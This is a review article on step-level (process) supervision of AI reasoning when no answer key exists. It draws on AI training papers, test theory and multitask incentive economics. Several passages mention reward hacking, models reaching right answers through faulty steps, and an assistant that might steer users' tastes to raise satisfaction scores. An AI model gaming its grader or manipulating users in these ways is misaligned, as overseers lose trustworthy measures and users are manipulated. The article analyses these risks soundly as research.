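# Step-Level Supervision Without Ground Truth: Evidence from Rubrics, Raters and AI Training

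## Step-level supervision, ground truth and the two ways of scoring

In step-level supervision, a grader scores each step of an AI system's reasoning separately, either to train the system or to check it. Much of the literature calls this "process supervision". In outcome supervision, the grader scores only the final result. Step-level supervision is possible because large language models write out their reasoning step by step before they give an answer, so a grader can read the reasoning as well as the answer.

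Researchers developed step-level supervision on mathematics problems with known answers. Ground truth is a standard that does not depend on the grader's opinion, such as a known answer or a test that a computer program passes or fails. Legal, medical, moral and literary reasoning also proceeds in steps, and people often grade it, but usually without an answer key. Whether step-level supervision can work on such reasoning is partly a question about AI training and partly an old question in educational measurement, the field that studies how examiners score work.

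### One problem with an answer and one without

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, illustrate their grading method with a short algebra problem. A fraction equals 2/5, and its denominator is 7 less than three times its numerator. What is the numerator? The answer is 14. Suppose a model makes a slip and writes:

1. Call the numerator x. The denominator is then 3x − 7.
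2. So x/(3x − 7) = 2/5.
3. Cross-multiplying gives 5x = 2(3x − 7).
4. So 5x = 6x − 7.
5. So x = 7.

An outcome grader compares 7 with 14 and marks the solution wrong. A step-level grader marks steps 1 to 3 right and step 4 wrong, because step 4 should read 5x = 6x − 14. The step-level grade shows where the solution failed. Step 5 is an odd case because it follows from step 4 but is still false.

Outcome supervision can also reward faulty working that happens to reach the right answer. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) give the example of a problem about how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice on every outing. Their model correctly answered 12, but its working stated that "there are 2 days in a day". Such cases were common. A model rewarded only for correct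 final answers got 23.5% of the problems wrong, hardly more than the 22.3% for a model trained to imitate complete human solutions. But where the final answer was correct, 19.8% of the rewarded model's solutions contained a faulty step, compared with 11.4% of the imitating model's.

Now take a question with no key. A hospital pharmacy sends up a syringe of blood thinner at ten times the prescribed dose. A nurse notices before giving the injection, the patient gets the right dose, and she comes to no harm. Should the hospital tell her about this near-miss? A model might argue as follows:

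1. The syringe held ten times the prescribed dose, and the nurse caught the error before any of the drug reached the patient.
2. The hospital's written policy requires staff to disclose errors that reach a patient, and leaves near-misses to the judgement of the medical team.
3. Telling the patient will worry her for a while, but it is more likely to strengthen her trust in the hospital than to weaken it.
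4. Her interest in knowing how her care went outweighs the worry, even though she came to no harm.
5. So the hospital should tell her.

An outcome grader sees only the recommendation in step 5 and can do little more than agree or disagree with it. A step-level grader can also assess the earlier steps. If the policy forbids staff to discuss near-misses, step 2 is false whatever the grader thinks of the recommendation. It is much less clear how the grader should handle step 4, which weighs the patient's interest against her worry.

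### Making step labels in mathematics

Grading every step by hand is too slow for AI training, so researchers usually build a process reward model, a language model trained or prompted to score individual steps. Training one requires many labeled steps. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) lists three common sources of labels: human annotators, sampled continuations, and automated judging.

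Step-level labels first came from human annotators. Uesato and colleagues showed each annotator the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and asked for the first step with a major mistake. A mistake was major if the step stated something incorrect, or if it had to be undone to reach the correct solution. They labelled all steps before the first major mistake "correct", and that step and all later ones "incorrect". They discarded about a fifth of the data because some annotators agreed poorly with the others and some problems were ambiguous, which left 9,856 labels on 1,560 solutions.

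At OpenAI, Lightman and colleagues scaled the method up to about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. Their labellers marked each step positive, negative or neutral (correct but making no progress), and for most of the project stopped at the first negative one. The researchers showed them the correct final answer, because it could help them clear up their own misunderstandings, but not a reference solution. The researchers also used the answer key to choose which solutions to label. They mostly picked ones that their current reward model rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, since each of these had to contain an error the model had missed.

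When the finished reward model chose among many attempts at each problem, the system solved 78.2% of a held-out set of competition-style problems. On recent science and mathematics exams, it scored 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on outcomes and 61.3% for a simple majority vote among the attempts.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, did away with the annotators. They defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer, which a computer can estimate. Take the solution up to a given step, have a second model finish it N times, and compare each ending with the known answer. Two labels are then possible:

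- hard label = 1 if at least one continuation reaches the known answer, otherwise 0
- soft label = (number of continuations that reach the known answer) / N

The team used eight continuations per step. If six of the eight continuations from step 3 of the fraction problem end in 14, the step gets a soft label of 0.75 and a hard label of 1. Most continuations from the faulty step 4 should end in 7, so its soft label should drop towards 0. In training, step rewards raised one small model's accuracy on grade-school problems from 77.9% to 84.1%, while outcome rewards, from a reward model that scored whole solutions, raised it to 81.8%.

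A wrong step does not always lower the count. The second model may notice the slip in step 4, repair it and arrive at 14, which gives the wrong step a good label. It may also make a mistake in a later line and lower the label of a correct step. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) treats these false positives and false negatives as the two basic errors of the method. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, trace the problem to the label's definition, because the count estimates future success rather than whether the present step is correct. They trained reward models on different kinds of labels and tested how well each model located the first error in a solution. On a scale from 0 to 100, labels from continuations gave a score of 40.1, labels from a judge model (a language model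 that grades other models' work) 46.5, and human labels 56.5, although the human set was less than a third as large as each of the other two.

### What fails without a known answer

The continuation method doesn't work without an answer key, because its formula counts how many continuations match the correct final answer. Refinements of the method still depend on that answer. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, note that the estimate remains "anchored to the final target". *StepWiser* (2025) trains a more elaborate step judge, but on labels that still derive from verified answers, and *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) defines the quality of a step as the probability that the final answer will be correct. If a model finished the hospital argument eight times from step 3, the number of times it recommended telling the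 patient would measure only how strongly that model leans towards disclosure.

Human labelling is still partly possible without ground truth, since people can read a step and form a view of it. But labellers no longer have the final answer to correct them when they misread a problem, and researchers can no longer use it to find persuasive solutions that are certainly wrong. Labellers are also harder to screen. Lightman and colleagues admitted only those who agreed at least 75% of the time with errors that the researchers had marked in advance, but in a moral argument the researchers' marks would also be opinions.

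A judge model can also score steps without ground truth. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) trains a step scorer without step labels or known answers. The method places a "correct" or "incorrect" marker after each step of a solution and measures the probability a language model assigns to those markers. It then trains the scorer to prefer the error positions that are most plausible across a whole batch of solutions. The scorer located first errors up to 15 percentage points more accurately than the same language model did as an ordinary judge. It was also less prone to reward hacking when used as a reward in training. In reward hacking, the model under training raises its score by exploiting flaws in the grader.

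This is probably the strongest evidence that step labels don't need an answer key. But the team could establish this only because the test problems had known errors and known answers. The same procedure would score every step of the hospital argument, but the scores alone wouldn't show whether they were any good. The team also had to correct its objective, which could become spuriously large when every solution in a batch was assigned the same error position, regardless of where the real errors were.

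The Chinese company DeepSeek dropped step rewards early in the development of its R1 model, even though it had plenty of mathematics to train on. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), it did so because steps in general reasoning are hard to define and hard to check for correctness, and because using a model to assign step rewards invites reward hacking. DeepSeek instead used fixed rules to set rewards for reasoning tasks. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists tasks without a reliable reward as a remaining challenge.

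### Four kinds of missing ground truth

Work on AI training often divides tasks into "verifiable" and "non-verifiable", but the second label covers situations that have little in common. *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025), on an AI agent that operates computers through the screen, applies it to general desktop tasks because they have neither an automatic checker nor a reference answer. Whether the agent changed the right setting is still a matter of fact, though a person would have to look to find out.

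In the mildest situation, the truth exists but takes work to check. The first two steps of the hospital argument are examples. The pharmacy's records would show what was in the syringe, and anyone with access can open the policy. Here researchers can pay for thorough checks on a sample and use the sample to test a cheaper grader.

In other cases the truth is known only later. Step 3 predicts how the patient will feel about the hospital, and the hospital could ask her a year later, though it would never learn how she would have felt had nobody told her. The same difficulty arises with agents that take many actions. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that it is often unclear whether a single action is correct, and developers have to estimate this from the eventual outcome. Old cases with known outcomes can serve as a test, provided that conditions have not changed too much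 since.

Expert disagreement is harder to interpret. Ten experienced clinicians might well disagree about step 4, but that would not prove that the step has no correct assessment. Raters disagree even about school arithmetic. For one model that Uesato and colleagues tested, 4.8% of the solutions with correct answers had a faulty step if both raters had to see the fault, and 18.0% did if one rater was enough. A panel's judgements, including how widely its members disagree, still give a grader an external reference to match.

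Finally, some questions may have no true answer, such as whether a poem should end on a quieter line. A grader can be consistent or inconsistent on such a question, but "correct" has no clear meaning. Whether step 4 of the hospital argument belongs in this category depends on one's view of ethics. A moral realist will say that the weighing has a right answer which some experts miss, while others will say that it only expresses a priority.

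The five lines thus contain at least three of the four situations, and most real subjective tasks are similarly mixed. Yang and colleagues call tasks that allow partial checks "semi-verifiable". The model in *Process-Supervised Reward Models for Verifying Clinical Note Generation* (2024) scores clinical notes step by step and gives low scores to an invented treatment, an omitted scan and a wrong follow-up date. Writing a good note takes judgement, but these errors can be checked against the record. *BioPRM* (2026) applies step scoring to biological laboratory protocols, and *PRO-Step* (2026) applies it to answers that draw on retrieved documents, where each step must be both logical and supported by the passages. *PRO-Step* also notes that research on step rewards "remains concentrated on formal reasoning". When a study reports success on a medical or legal task, some of that success may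 come from the checkable parts.

Labelling instructions can bias the result in the same direction. *VersaPRM* (2025), which extends step scoring beyond mathematics, counts a step as good only if it is correct, verifiable, appropriate and insightful, and has the grader mark a step as bad if checking it would take extensive effort. Lightman and colleagues' instructions likewise reserved positive and neutral labels for steps whose computations are easy to verify. Such a rule does little harm in mathematics, but in the hospital argument it would penalise step 1 for requiring a trip to the pharmacy and step 4 for being a value judgement, even if both were sound.

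### The argument for supervising process

Step labels are much easier to obtain in mathematics than elsewhere, but Ought, a research organisation that was studying how AI could help with literature reviews, argues in its essay *The spectrum* (2022) that step-level supervision matters most where outcomes are hard to judge. As an alternative to judging outcomes, Ought describes a "process-based system", which is built from subtasks that people can understand, with direct supervision of the reasoning steps.

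One half of the argument is that if AI systems can learn only from outcomes, they will become good at persuading people and holding their attention well before they are useful for long-term decisions. Gathering data on outcomes is "somewhere between expensive and impossible" for forecasts over decades, public policy or institutional planning, but it is easy to collect data on whether people keep watching a video or change their minds in a short conversation.

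The other half concerns safety. Any measurable outcome is a stand-in for what people want, and corrupting the measure may be easier for a capable enough system than doing the job. Ought proposes training a system to imitate actions that a well-informed supervisor judges good in advance, rather than actions that scored well in hindsight. Uesato and colleagues give the example of an assistant trained to maximise users' total satisfaction, which might steer people towards tastes that are easier to satisfy. If it were rewarded for ratings of individual actions instead, changing a user's future tastes would not increase its reward.

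The reasoning is sound, but it assumes that somebody can grade the steps. Ought points out that engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood the plan and the parts, even though they had never seen an earlier copy succeed. But they could test many of the parts on the ground. Breaking a long task into short ones helps when the short ones have answers that arrive sooner or are easier to check. This helps with the first three steps of the hospital argument, but it isolates step 4 without making that step easier to grade.

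Step-level supervision also had its first successes in mathematics, the kind of task where the argument for it is weakest. Uesato and colleagues recommend outcome feedback where a reliable and complete measure exists and process feedback elsewhere, but they experimented on school arithmetic, which has such a measure. They also give a good reason for caution, which is that bad working in mathematics usually leads to a wrong answer, so rewarding answers also tends to reward good working. Their outcome-trained reward model agreed with the human step labels on 85% of steps, but with the outcome labels it had trained on for only 77%. In other fields bad conduct can improve the measured result, as when manipulation raises reported satisfaction. Lightman and colleagues call it "unknown" how far their results extend beyond mathematics, and they judged every selected solution by its final answer.

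### Scoring by parts and scoring as a whole

Examiners have long graded work that has no answer key, and they too can grade the whole or the parts. In holistic scoring the examiner gives the work a single mark, while in analytic scoring the examiner marks each criterion separately and then combines the marks. Analytic scoring usually relies on a rubric, a written set of criteria that may carry different weights. The hospital argument might get 4 out of 6 overall, or separate marks for accuracy, use of the relevant rules, attention to the patient's point of view, and clarity. Like step-level supervision, analytic scoring is attractive because it shows where the work is weak. But the extra marks are informative only if the examiner can judge each criterion separately, and an overall impression easily influences all of them, which is known as the halo effect.

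Researchers in educational measurement judge scores by their reliability and validity. Reliability is how far the scores would repeat with another grader, task or occasion. Validity is how far they reflect the quality the examiner wants to measure. Examiners who all favour long answers will agree closely, so their scores will be reliable but invalid. An answer key provides a direct test of validity. Without one, reliability is much easier to measure than validity, and high agreement among a study's graders does not establish that their scores are valid.

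### A criterion is not a step

Research on analytic scoring bears on step-level supervision, although an analytic rubric divides work into qualities and step-level supervision divides it into consecutive steps. In the hospital argument, for example, accuracy is a quality of all five lines, while Step 3 is a single line with its own accuracy, relevance and clarity.

The vocabulary of AI research blurs this distinction. *Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling* (Sanders, Weir and colleagues, 2026) builds checklists of about 250 typical errors from failed solutions to problems with known answers. A judge model then checks a summary of each new solution against the list and rejects the solution if any item applies. The checklist concerns reasoning, yet no step receives a score. *VersaPRM*, by contrast, applies several criteria within each step. Education research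 sometimes divides work by sequence too. *MathEDU* (2025) has a model mark students' mathematics by deciding whether the answer is right, finding the incorrect equations, and writing feedback that helps the student correct them.

An examiner with the whole text in view can mark criteria such as clarity and accuracy in any order, but the score of a step depends on the steps before it. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) points out that later steps inherit an earlier error, which leaves their individual correctness "ill-defined". The last line of the fraction problem is hard to judge for this reason, since x = 7 follows from a faulty equation. The paper therefore labels prefixes, meaning the solution up to a given step. Once a prefix is wrong, every longer one is wrong too.

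The rules for combining scores differ as well. A typical rubric adds up marks, so a strength in one criterion can make up for a weakness in another. Lightman and colleagues multiply the probabilities that each step is correct, and Wang and colleagues take the lowest step score, so one bad step gives the whole solution a low score. According to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), adding up step rewards in training lets a model make up for incorrect steps with a few high-scoring ones.

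Neither rule suits the hospital argument very well. Suppose step 3 is mistaken and disclosure would weaken the patient's trust. She may still have a claim to know, in which case step 4 and the conclusion hold. A grader who stops at the first error would discard both, while one who adds up marks could let a false account of the hospital's policy pass because the other four lines are good. Graders also have to decide where each step begins and ends. Zhang and colleagues could split mathematical solutions automatically at every blank line, but a paragraph of a legal opinion may contain three inferences or none.

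## When separate step scores can carry information, in theory

Suppose a grader has divided the hospital argument into five steps and marks each out of ten. The five marks may carry more information than a single overall mark would, or she may have recorded the same impression five times. Test theory has tools for distinguishing these cases. If the marks then become rewards for training, results from learning theory and economics also matter.

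### How many judgements ten scores are worth

Test theory treats a score as a sum:

observed score = true quality + error

The error covers anything that moves the score away from the quality of the work, such as a misreading or a preference for confident prose. Averaging a grader's scores for several steps cancels much of the error if the errors are independent, but little of it if they all push the scores in the same direction.

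Say that each step score has error variance σ² (the average squared error), and that the errors on any two steps correlate at r. The sum of k errors then has variance kσ² + k(k − 1)rσ², with one term for the errors themselves and one for all the pairs. Dividing by k² gives the error variance of the average:

σ² × (1 + (k − 1)r) / k

The average of n independent scores would have error variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the effective number of independent judgements:

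effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Ten step scores with unrelated errors count as ten independent judgements. If the errors are correlated at r = 0.1, the ten scores count as about 5.3 judgements, at r = 0.5 as about 1.8, and at r = 0.9 as about 1.1. The effective number can never exceed 1/r, so dividing the work into finer steps helps only so much. At r = 0.5, even a hundred step scores count as fewer than two independent judgements.

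The halo effect, which researchers have measured in essay marking, is one source of correlated errors, but there are others. A grader who misunderstands the case at step 1 will carry the misunderstanding through to step 5, and one who has read the conclusion and dislikes it may mark down every step that leads to it. A judge model that scores all the steps in one pass can have the same problems.

The r in the formula is the correlation between errors, not between scores. Good writers tend to write good steps, so even a perfect grader's step scores would correlate. In mathematics, researchers can subtract the correct label from each score and look at the errors directly. Without an answer key, a second grader can partly fill that role. If Ann's marks for step 2 correlate more strongly with her own marks for step 4 than with Ben's, the difference probably comes from Ann's halo effect. But if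 Ann and Ben both favour long sentences, comparing their marks will not reveal that shared bias.

Shared error does less harm when the purpose is to find the weakest step. The difference between two step scores has error variance 2σ²(1 − r), which shrinks as the error correlation r rises. A grader who dislikes the whole argument and takes two marks off every step will still rank the steps correctly. But halo can also pull the scores for a good step and a bad step towards the same overall impression, which shrinks the difference the grader was supposed to detect.

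### More graders or more criteria

A single correlation does not show where the error comes from. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and his colleagues developed in the 1960s and early 1970s and Robert Brennan later extended, divides the variance in scores among its sources. Suppose several graders mark the same set of works on the same criteria. Their scores then vary for seven reasons:

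- work: some works are better overall
- grader: some graders are more severe
- criterion: high marks are harder to get on some criteria
- work × grader: a grader likes or dislikes a particular work, whatever the criterion
- work × criterion: a particular work is, say, accurate but unclear
- grader × criterion: a grader is strict about, say, clarity
- everything else, including random error

A grader's halo falls mostly under work × grader. If all the graders mark all the works, severity and hard criteria shift every work equally and do not affect the ranking. The error in a work's average score then has this variance:

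V(work × grader) / graders + V(work × criterion) / criteria + V(everything else) / (graders × criteria)

Adding criteria does not reduce the first term, and adding graders does not reduce the second. The usual summary is the generalizability coefficient, which is V(work) divided by the sum of V(work) and this error. It ranges from 0 to 1 and is analogous to a reliability coefficient.

Two invented exams show how much the split matters. In both, V(work) is 40 and V(everything else) is 30. In exam A, work × grader accounts for 20 and work × criterion for 10. In exam B, they account for 5 and 25. Each work receives ten scores, and the examiners can arrange them in four ways:

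| Arrangement of the ten scores | Coefficient, exam A | Coefficient, exam B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 grader, 10 criteria | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| 2 graders, 5 criteria each | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| 5 graders, 2 criteria each | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| 10 graders, 1 criterion each | 0.73 | 0.58 |

In exam A, one grader with a long rubric is the worst choice. A single grader's errors on two criteria correlate at 20/60, or 0.33, so ten scores from that grader are equivalent to 2.5 independent judgements. In exam B the correlation is only 0.08, and ten scores are equivalent to 5.7 independent judgements. A pilot in which a few graders mark the same works is enough to estimate the components and predict whether a larger project should spend its money on graders or on criteria.

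The table counts differences between criteria as error, which makes sense if the aim is one overall mark and the criteria are a sample of those the examiners might have used. But those differences are what make separate scores useful to a student who wants to know what to improve. Reporting a score for each criterion might be worthwhile for exam B but probably isn't for exam A.

### Haberman's test

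Even when two qualities really differ, a separate score for one of them may be too noisy to use. Haberman (2008), in *When Can Subscores Have Value?*, proposed guidelines for deciding this in the case of subscores, meaning scores on part of a test, such as the geometry questions in a mathematics exam. The examiner wants to know a candidate's true subscore, the one she would get without measurement error, and can estimate it either from the observed subscore or from the observed total. The subscore has added value only if it gives the better estimate, which happens when

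reliability of the subscore > (correlation of true subscore with true total)² × reliability of the total

The left side is the share of variance in true subscores that the observed subscore can predict, and the right side is the share that the observed total can predict. The total often predicts more because it is based on many more questions.

Suppose a subscore has a reliability of 0.60 and the test's total score has a reliability of 0.85. If the true subscore correlates with the true total at 0.95, the observed total explains 0.95² × 0.85 = 0.77 of the variance in true subscores, while the observed subscore explains only 0.60, so reporting the subscore adds nothing. If the correlation is 0.70, the total explains only 0.70² × 0.85 = 0.42, and the subscore is worth reporting. The two predict equally well at a correlation of about 0.84.

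*An NCME Instructional Module on Subscores* (Sinharay, Puhan and Haberman, 2011) applies the method to a real test for prospective primary-school teachers, with 30 multiple-choice questions in each of four subjects. The subscore reliabilities, with the corresponding values for the total in parentheses, were 0.71 (0.72) for language arts, 0.85 (0.76) for mathematics, 0.67 (0.74) for social studies and 0.72 (0.79) for science. Only mathematics passed, because it was the only subject where the subscore reliability was higher than the value for the total.

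Their example of one candidate shows how far the two estimates can differ. She scored 12 in mathematics, where the average was 19.4, but her total of 75 was close to the average of 78.6. Her estimated true mathematics score was 13.1 based on her mathematics subscore, 18.3 based on her total, and 14.4 based on a weighted combination of both.

Short subscores are much less reliable. Sinharay and colleagues split the mathematics and science questions into three parallel forms with ten questions per subject, a length that real score reports sometimes use. Of the candidates who fell in roughly the bottom quarter for science on the first form, 34% scored above the bottom quarter on the second and 49% did so on the third. Among 373 candidates who looked weak in mathematics and strong in science on the first form, only about half did better in science than in mathematics on either of the other forms.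 Candidates' science scores on one form correlated at 0.42 with their science scores on the next, but at 0.50 with their total scores on the next.

Such failures are common. Sinharay (2010), in *When Can Subscores Be Expected To Have Added Value?*, applied Haberman's criterion to 25 tests in use. In 16 of them no subscore had added value, although candidates received subscores on several of the 16. In the other nine, which averaged at least 24 questions per subscore, only some of the subscores met the criterion. Simulations in the same study suggested that, to have added value, a subscore needs about 20 questions and a correlation with other subscores below about 0.85 after correction for measurement error.

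Expert agreement that a test measures several skills does not guarantee that its scores will distinguish them. Sinharay and colleagues describe a test of computer and information skills for which a committee of experts had identified seven areas of performance. The candidates' answers showed only one underlying dimension, and the testing company reports a single score. The same could happen with a rubric that lists seven criteria for legal or moral reasoning.

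Examiners who still want separate scores can combine each subscore with the total. On the teachers' test, a weighted average of the two predicted the true subscores better than either did alone, with values between 0.79 and 0.87. A trainer can likewise combine a noisy step score with a steadier overall mark, but this helps only if the step score contains some information of its own.

A subscore can pass Haberman's test and still not be valid. The "true" score in this theory is the average a candidate would get over many repetitions, so it includes any bias that repeats every time. Sinharay and colleagues found little evidence that subscores relate to anything outside the test, and the one exception they cite is an unpublished analysis from 1981. *Subscores and Validity* (Haberman, 2008) also sets an upper limit on how much subscores can add to the total score in predicting an outside measure.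 The gain in explained variance can't exceed the reliability of the part of the subscores that the total score can't predict. If that part is mostly noise, subscores will add little to the prediction of any outside measure.

### What changes when steps replace subscores

A typical step score is one judgement of one line, while a good subscore draws on two dozen questions. The mathematics subscore above has 30 questions and a reliability of 0.85, which implies a reliability of only about 0.16 for a single question. An expert's judgement of a step should be more reliable than one multiple-choice answer, but showing that its reliability reaches even 0.60 would require repeated grading.

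Steps with the same number can also serve different functions in different works. All candidates answer the same geometry questions, so an examiner can correlate geometry scores with totals. But step 3 of the hospital argument is a prediction, while step 3 of another argument might quote a statute. Researchers therefore have to sort steps by function, for example into facts, rules, predictions and value judgements, before they can run Haberman's test. This sorting is fairly natural for legal opinions but much less so for an essay on a poem.

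On the other hand, steps can differ in kind more than rubric criteria do. Whether the syringe held ten times the prescribed dose has little to do with how much weight the patient's worry deserves. A grader who misreads the pharmacy's records is not especially likely to misjudge the ethics too, unless a halo effect links the two judgments. Giving the factual steps to one grader and the ethical ones to another would remove most of that link, as long as each grader still sees enough of the argument to understand the steps. Separate scores look most promising for arguments like this one, which mix factual and ethical steps.

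Haberman's comparison also assumes that the total is a sum of parts and that the goal is to minimise average prediction error. A ten-step proof with one false step would score nine out of ten as a sum, even though it fails to prove its conclusion. A step score that finds the false step is valuable in that case, even if step scores and totals correlate strongly across thousands of proofs. For arguments whose considerations add together, a summed total is a more reasonable description and Haberman's test is more relevant.

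AI training averages over a very large number of step scores, which reduces random errors but not a preference that the grader applies to every work. Training will reproduce that preference. In a similar case, Sinharay and colleagues call it a "common misconception" that averaging subscores over a whole school makes them informative, since those averages can also fail to add anything to the average total.

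### Whether outcomes can teach the steps

Exam scores describe finished work, but training scores have to improve the policy, the model that is learning. For that purpose, it may not matter whether anyone grades the steps. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) compares two sets of training data, both made up of solutions written by an earlier policy. In the first set, every step has its own reward, while in the second, each solution has only the sum of its step rewards. The paper's main theorem shows that a learner can turn the second set into data nearly as good as the first.

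The learner searches a collection of candidate reward functions for the one whose step rewards, added up over each solution, come closest to the recorded totals. It then uses that function to fill in the missing step rewards. A shopper could recover prices in much the same way from a pile of receipts that list the items but show only a total, provided that the items recur in different combinations. For any new policy, the filled-in rewards misjudge its average total reward by at most about

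H^(3/2) × √(C × log(M/δ) / N)

Here H is the number of steps per solution, N the number of solutions, M the number of candidate reward functions and δ the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. C measures coverage. It is the largest factor by which the new policy takes any action in any situation more often than the earlier policy did.

It isn't obvious that this should work, because the learner might overrate step 2, underrate step 5 by the same amount, and still match the totals. The proof relies on solutions that reach the same situation and then continue differently. If the errors before that situation varied a lot, the continuations couldn't cancel all of them, and some totals would be wrong. Jia and colleagues conclude that any advantage of step rewards in practice "likely stems from algorithmic limitations" rather than from a lack of information in outcomes.

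Several of the theorem's assumptions fail for the reasoning at issue here. It assumes that the total is the sum of the true step rewards. The model that wrote "there are 2 days in a day" and still answered 12 would get full marks for its outcome, so no amount of outcome data would penalise that step in that solution. The theorem also assumes that the recorded totals are correct. For the hospital argument, the total would be somebody's overall opinion, and the method would spread that opinion, including its halo effect, over the five steps. The theorem compares two ways of observing the same true reward. Without ground truth, trainers have to choose between two different and possibly biased measurements, and the theorem doesn't show which is better.

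Coverage is a problem even in mathematics. A language model adds words to a growing text, so each situation includes everything it has written so far, and two solutions rarely share a situation. Jia and colleagues note that C then becomes roughly as large as the corresponding ratio for whole solutions, which can grow exponentially with their length. The guarantee is therefore weakest for language models, the systems that prompted the question.

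Even where the guarantee holds, the bound requires data in proportion to H³ to keep the error constant, a factor of a thousand for ten steps. Real learners may need far less than this worst case, but when a result holds only "up to polynomial factors", step scores could still greatly reduce the data needed in practice. Separately, step rewards may make individual gradient updates less noisy.

In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) extend the analysis to policies that gather new data as they learn. With good coverage, outcome rewards are again almost as informative as step rewards. But they also construct a family of problems, only two steps long, in which the rewards depend on d features. The number of attempts a learner needs grows roughly with d² under step rewards but exponentially with d under outcome rewards. They also show that fitting a reward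 model first and exploring afterwards, as many practical systems do, can keep the learner from ever collecting the data that would correct the model.

A different calculation favours step labels from the start. Guo (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, studies how many labelled examples it takes to train a verifier, a model that decides whether a chain of reasoning reaches the right answer. If different models can reach the same answers by different routes, step labels reduce this number by a factor of about n / ln n for chains of n steps, or roughly 4.3 for ten steps and 6.7 for twenty. On competition mathematics, with chains averaging 14.3 steps, the formula predicts a factor of 5.4, and the observed factor was 4.8. Guo concedes that the theory's absolute numbers are far too loose to use, so only the ratio is informative.

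That ratio assumes the step labels are correct. If a share η of the labels is wrong at random, Guo multiplies the advantage by (1 − 2η)². With 6.5% wrong labels, about the rate in OpenAI's large human-labelled set, the advantage falls by a quarter. It disappears when about 26% of the labels are wrong for a ten-step chain, or about 31% for a twenty-step chain. These break-even points are rough because the theory fixes the ratio only up to a constant. Graders of moral or literary reasoning could easily disagree more often than that, and their errors would not be random.

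### When outcome training produces step checking

A model can sometimes learn to check steps from outcome labels. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small judge model to reason about a solution in writing, label every step and then predict whether the final answer was right. They rewarded only the prediction about the final answer. On ProcessBench, a test of finding the first error in mathematical solutions, the model's score rose from 60.3 to 85.2 out of 100 after training on 3,200 solutions with outcome labels. On tasks where an AI agent takes many actions, the same training raised accuracy at locating the first error only from 43.7% to 49.1%.

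Fan and colleagues derive a bound that helps to explain the difference. The information about step correctness in the judge's written reasoning is at least

(uncertainty about the outcome before reasoning) − (uncertainty due to wrong predictions) − (uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the correctness of every step is known)

Suppose the outcome is equally likely to be right or wrong, which is 1 bit of uncertainty, and the trained judge predicts it wrongly 10% of the time, which leaves at most 0.47 bits. The reasoning must then contain at least 0.53 bits about the outcome. In mathematics, knowing which steps are correct leaves little uncertainty about whether the answer is correct. If it leaves 0.1 bits, the reasoning must contain at least 0.43 bits about the steps. If it leaves 0.6 bits, the bound is negative, so the reasoning may contain no information about the steps.

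The hospital argument probably belongs with the second case. A grader who knew the first three steps were correct would still not know whether the hospital should tell the patient, because the answer depends on the weighing in step 4. A judge could learn to predict a panel's verdict on such arguments from their conclusion and tone, without checking the facts. Fan and colleagues list shortcuts like this among the conditions that weaken the effect.

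Trainers who have trustworthy outcomes can also turn them into step rewards. The continuation method scores a step by the chance of success after it, but Jia and colleagues prove that a policy trained on such scores can lose at least a third of the maximum possible reward, even if the scores are exact. Rewarding a step for how much it changes the chance of success from the average at that point avoids this problem.

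A model might solve a three-step problem 60% of the time. One solution has a 0.9 chance of success after each of its first two steps but ends in a wrong answer (0), for a total of 1.8. Another has chances of 0.3 and 0.4 and ends in the right answer (1), for a total of 1.7, so the wrong solution scores higher. Adding up the changes in the chance of success at each step instead gives −0.6 for the wrong solution and +0.4 for the right one. These changes sum to the final result minus the starting chance, so a high chance early on counts only once. Both methods still need an outcome that somebody can check.

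### Paying for the part that is measured

The discussion so far has assumed that grading does not affect the work being graded. Once scores become rewards, the work changes in response, and a score that used to describe it accurately may no longer do so. Economists have studied this problem in employment contracts. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, discuss the dispute over whether to pay teachers according to their students' test results. The tests measure basic skills but not curiosity, creative thinking or the ability to write and speak well, which a good teacher also develops.

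Suppose a teacher on a fixed salary is happy to work 40 hours a week and doesn't mind how she divides them between basic skills and everything else. The school values both and gets nothing useful if either is missing, so let the value of her work be the hours on basic skills multiplied by the hours on everything else. On a fixed salary she'll follow the school's wishes and spend 20 hours on each, which is worth 400. If the school then adds a bonus for test results, she earns more for each hour she moves to basic skills, so she moves all of them. The value falls to zero, even if the bonus leads her to work longer. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that in this type of situation the best contract contains no bonus at all, even for a worker who doesn't mind financial risk.

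This is an extreme case, because the teacher can swap one hour freely for another. More generally, and leaving out noise in the measurement, the best bonus rate in their model is

value of extra measured effort − (value of unmeasured effort × amount of it that each extra unit of measured effort displaces)

Suppose an hour spent on basic skills and an hour spent on unmeasured work are each worth 10. If an extra hour on basic skills displaces half an hour of unmeasured work, the right bonus is 5. If it displaces a full hour, the right bonus is zero. If it displaces half an hour but an unmeasured hour is worth 30, the right bonus is −5, and the school would do better to discourage test preparation. When the worker dislikes risk, noise in the measurement reduces a positive bonus further.

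The displacement can also be negative. If practising basic skills makes the rest easier to teach, the two activities are complements, and the bonus should be larger than the value of the basic skills alone. Mathematics seems close to this case, since sound working and correct answers usually go together. There is less reason to expect this in moral or literary reasoning. An answer to a moral question can cite the hospital's policy correctly in every line without addressing what the patient would want to know.

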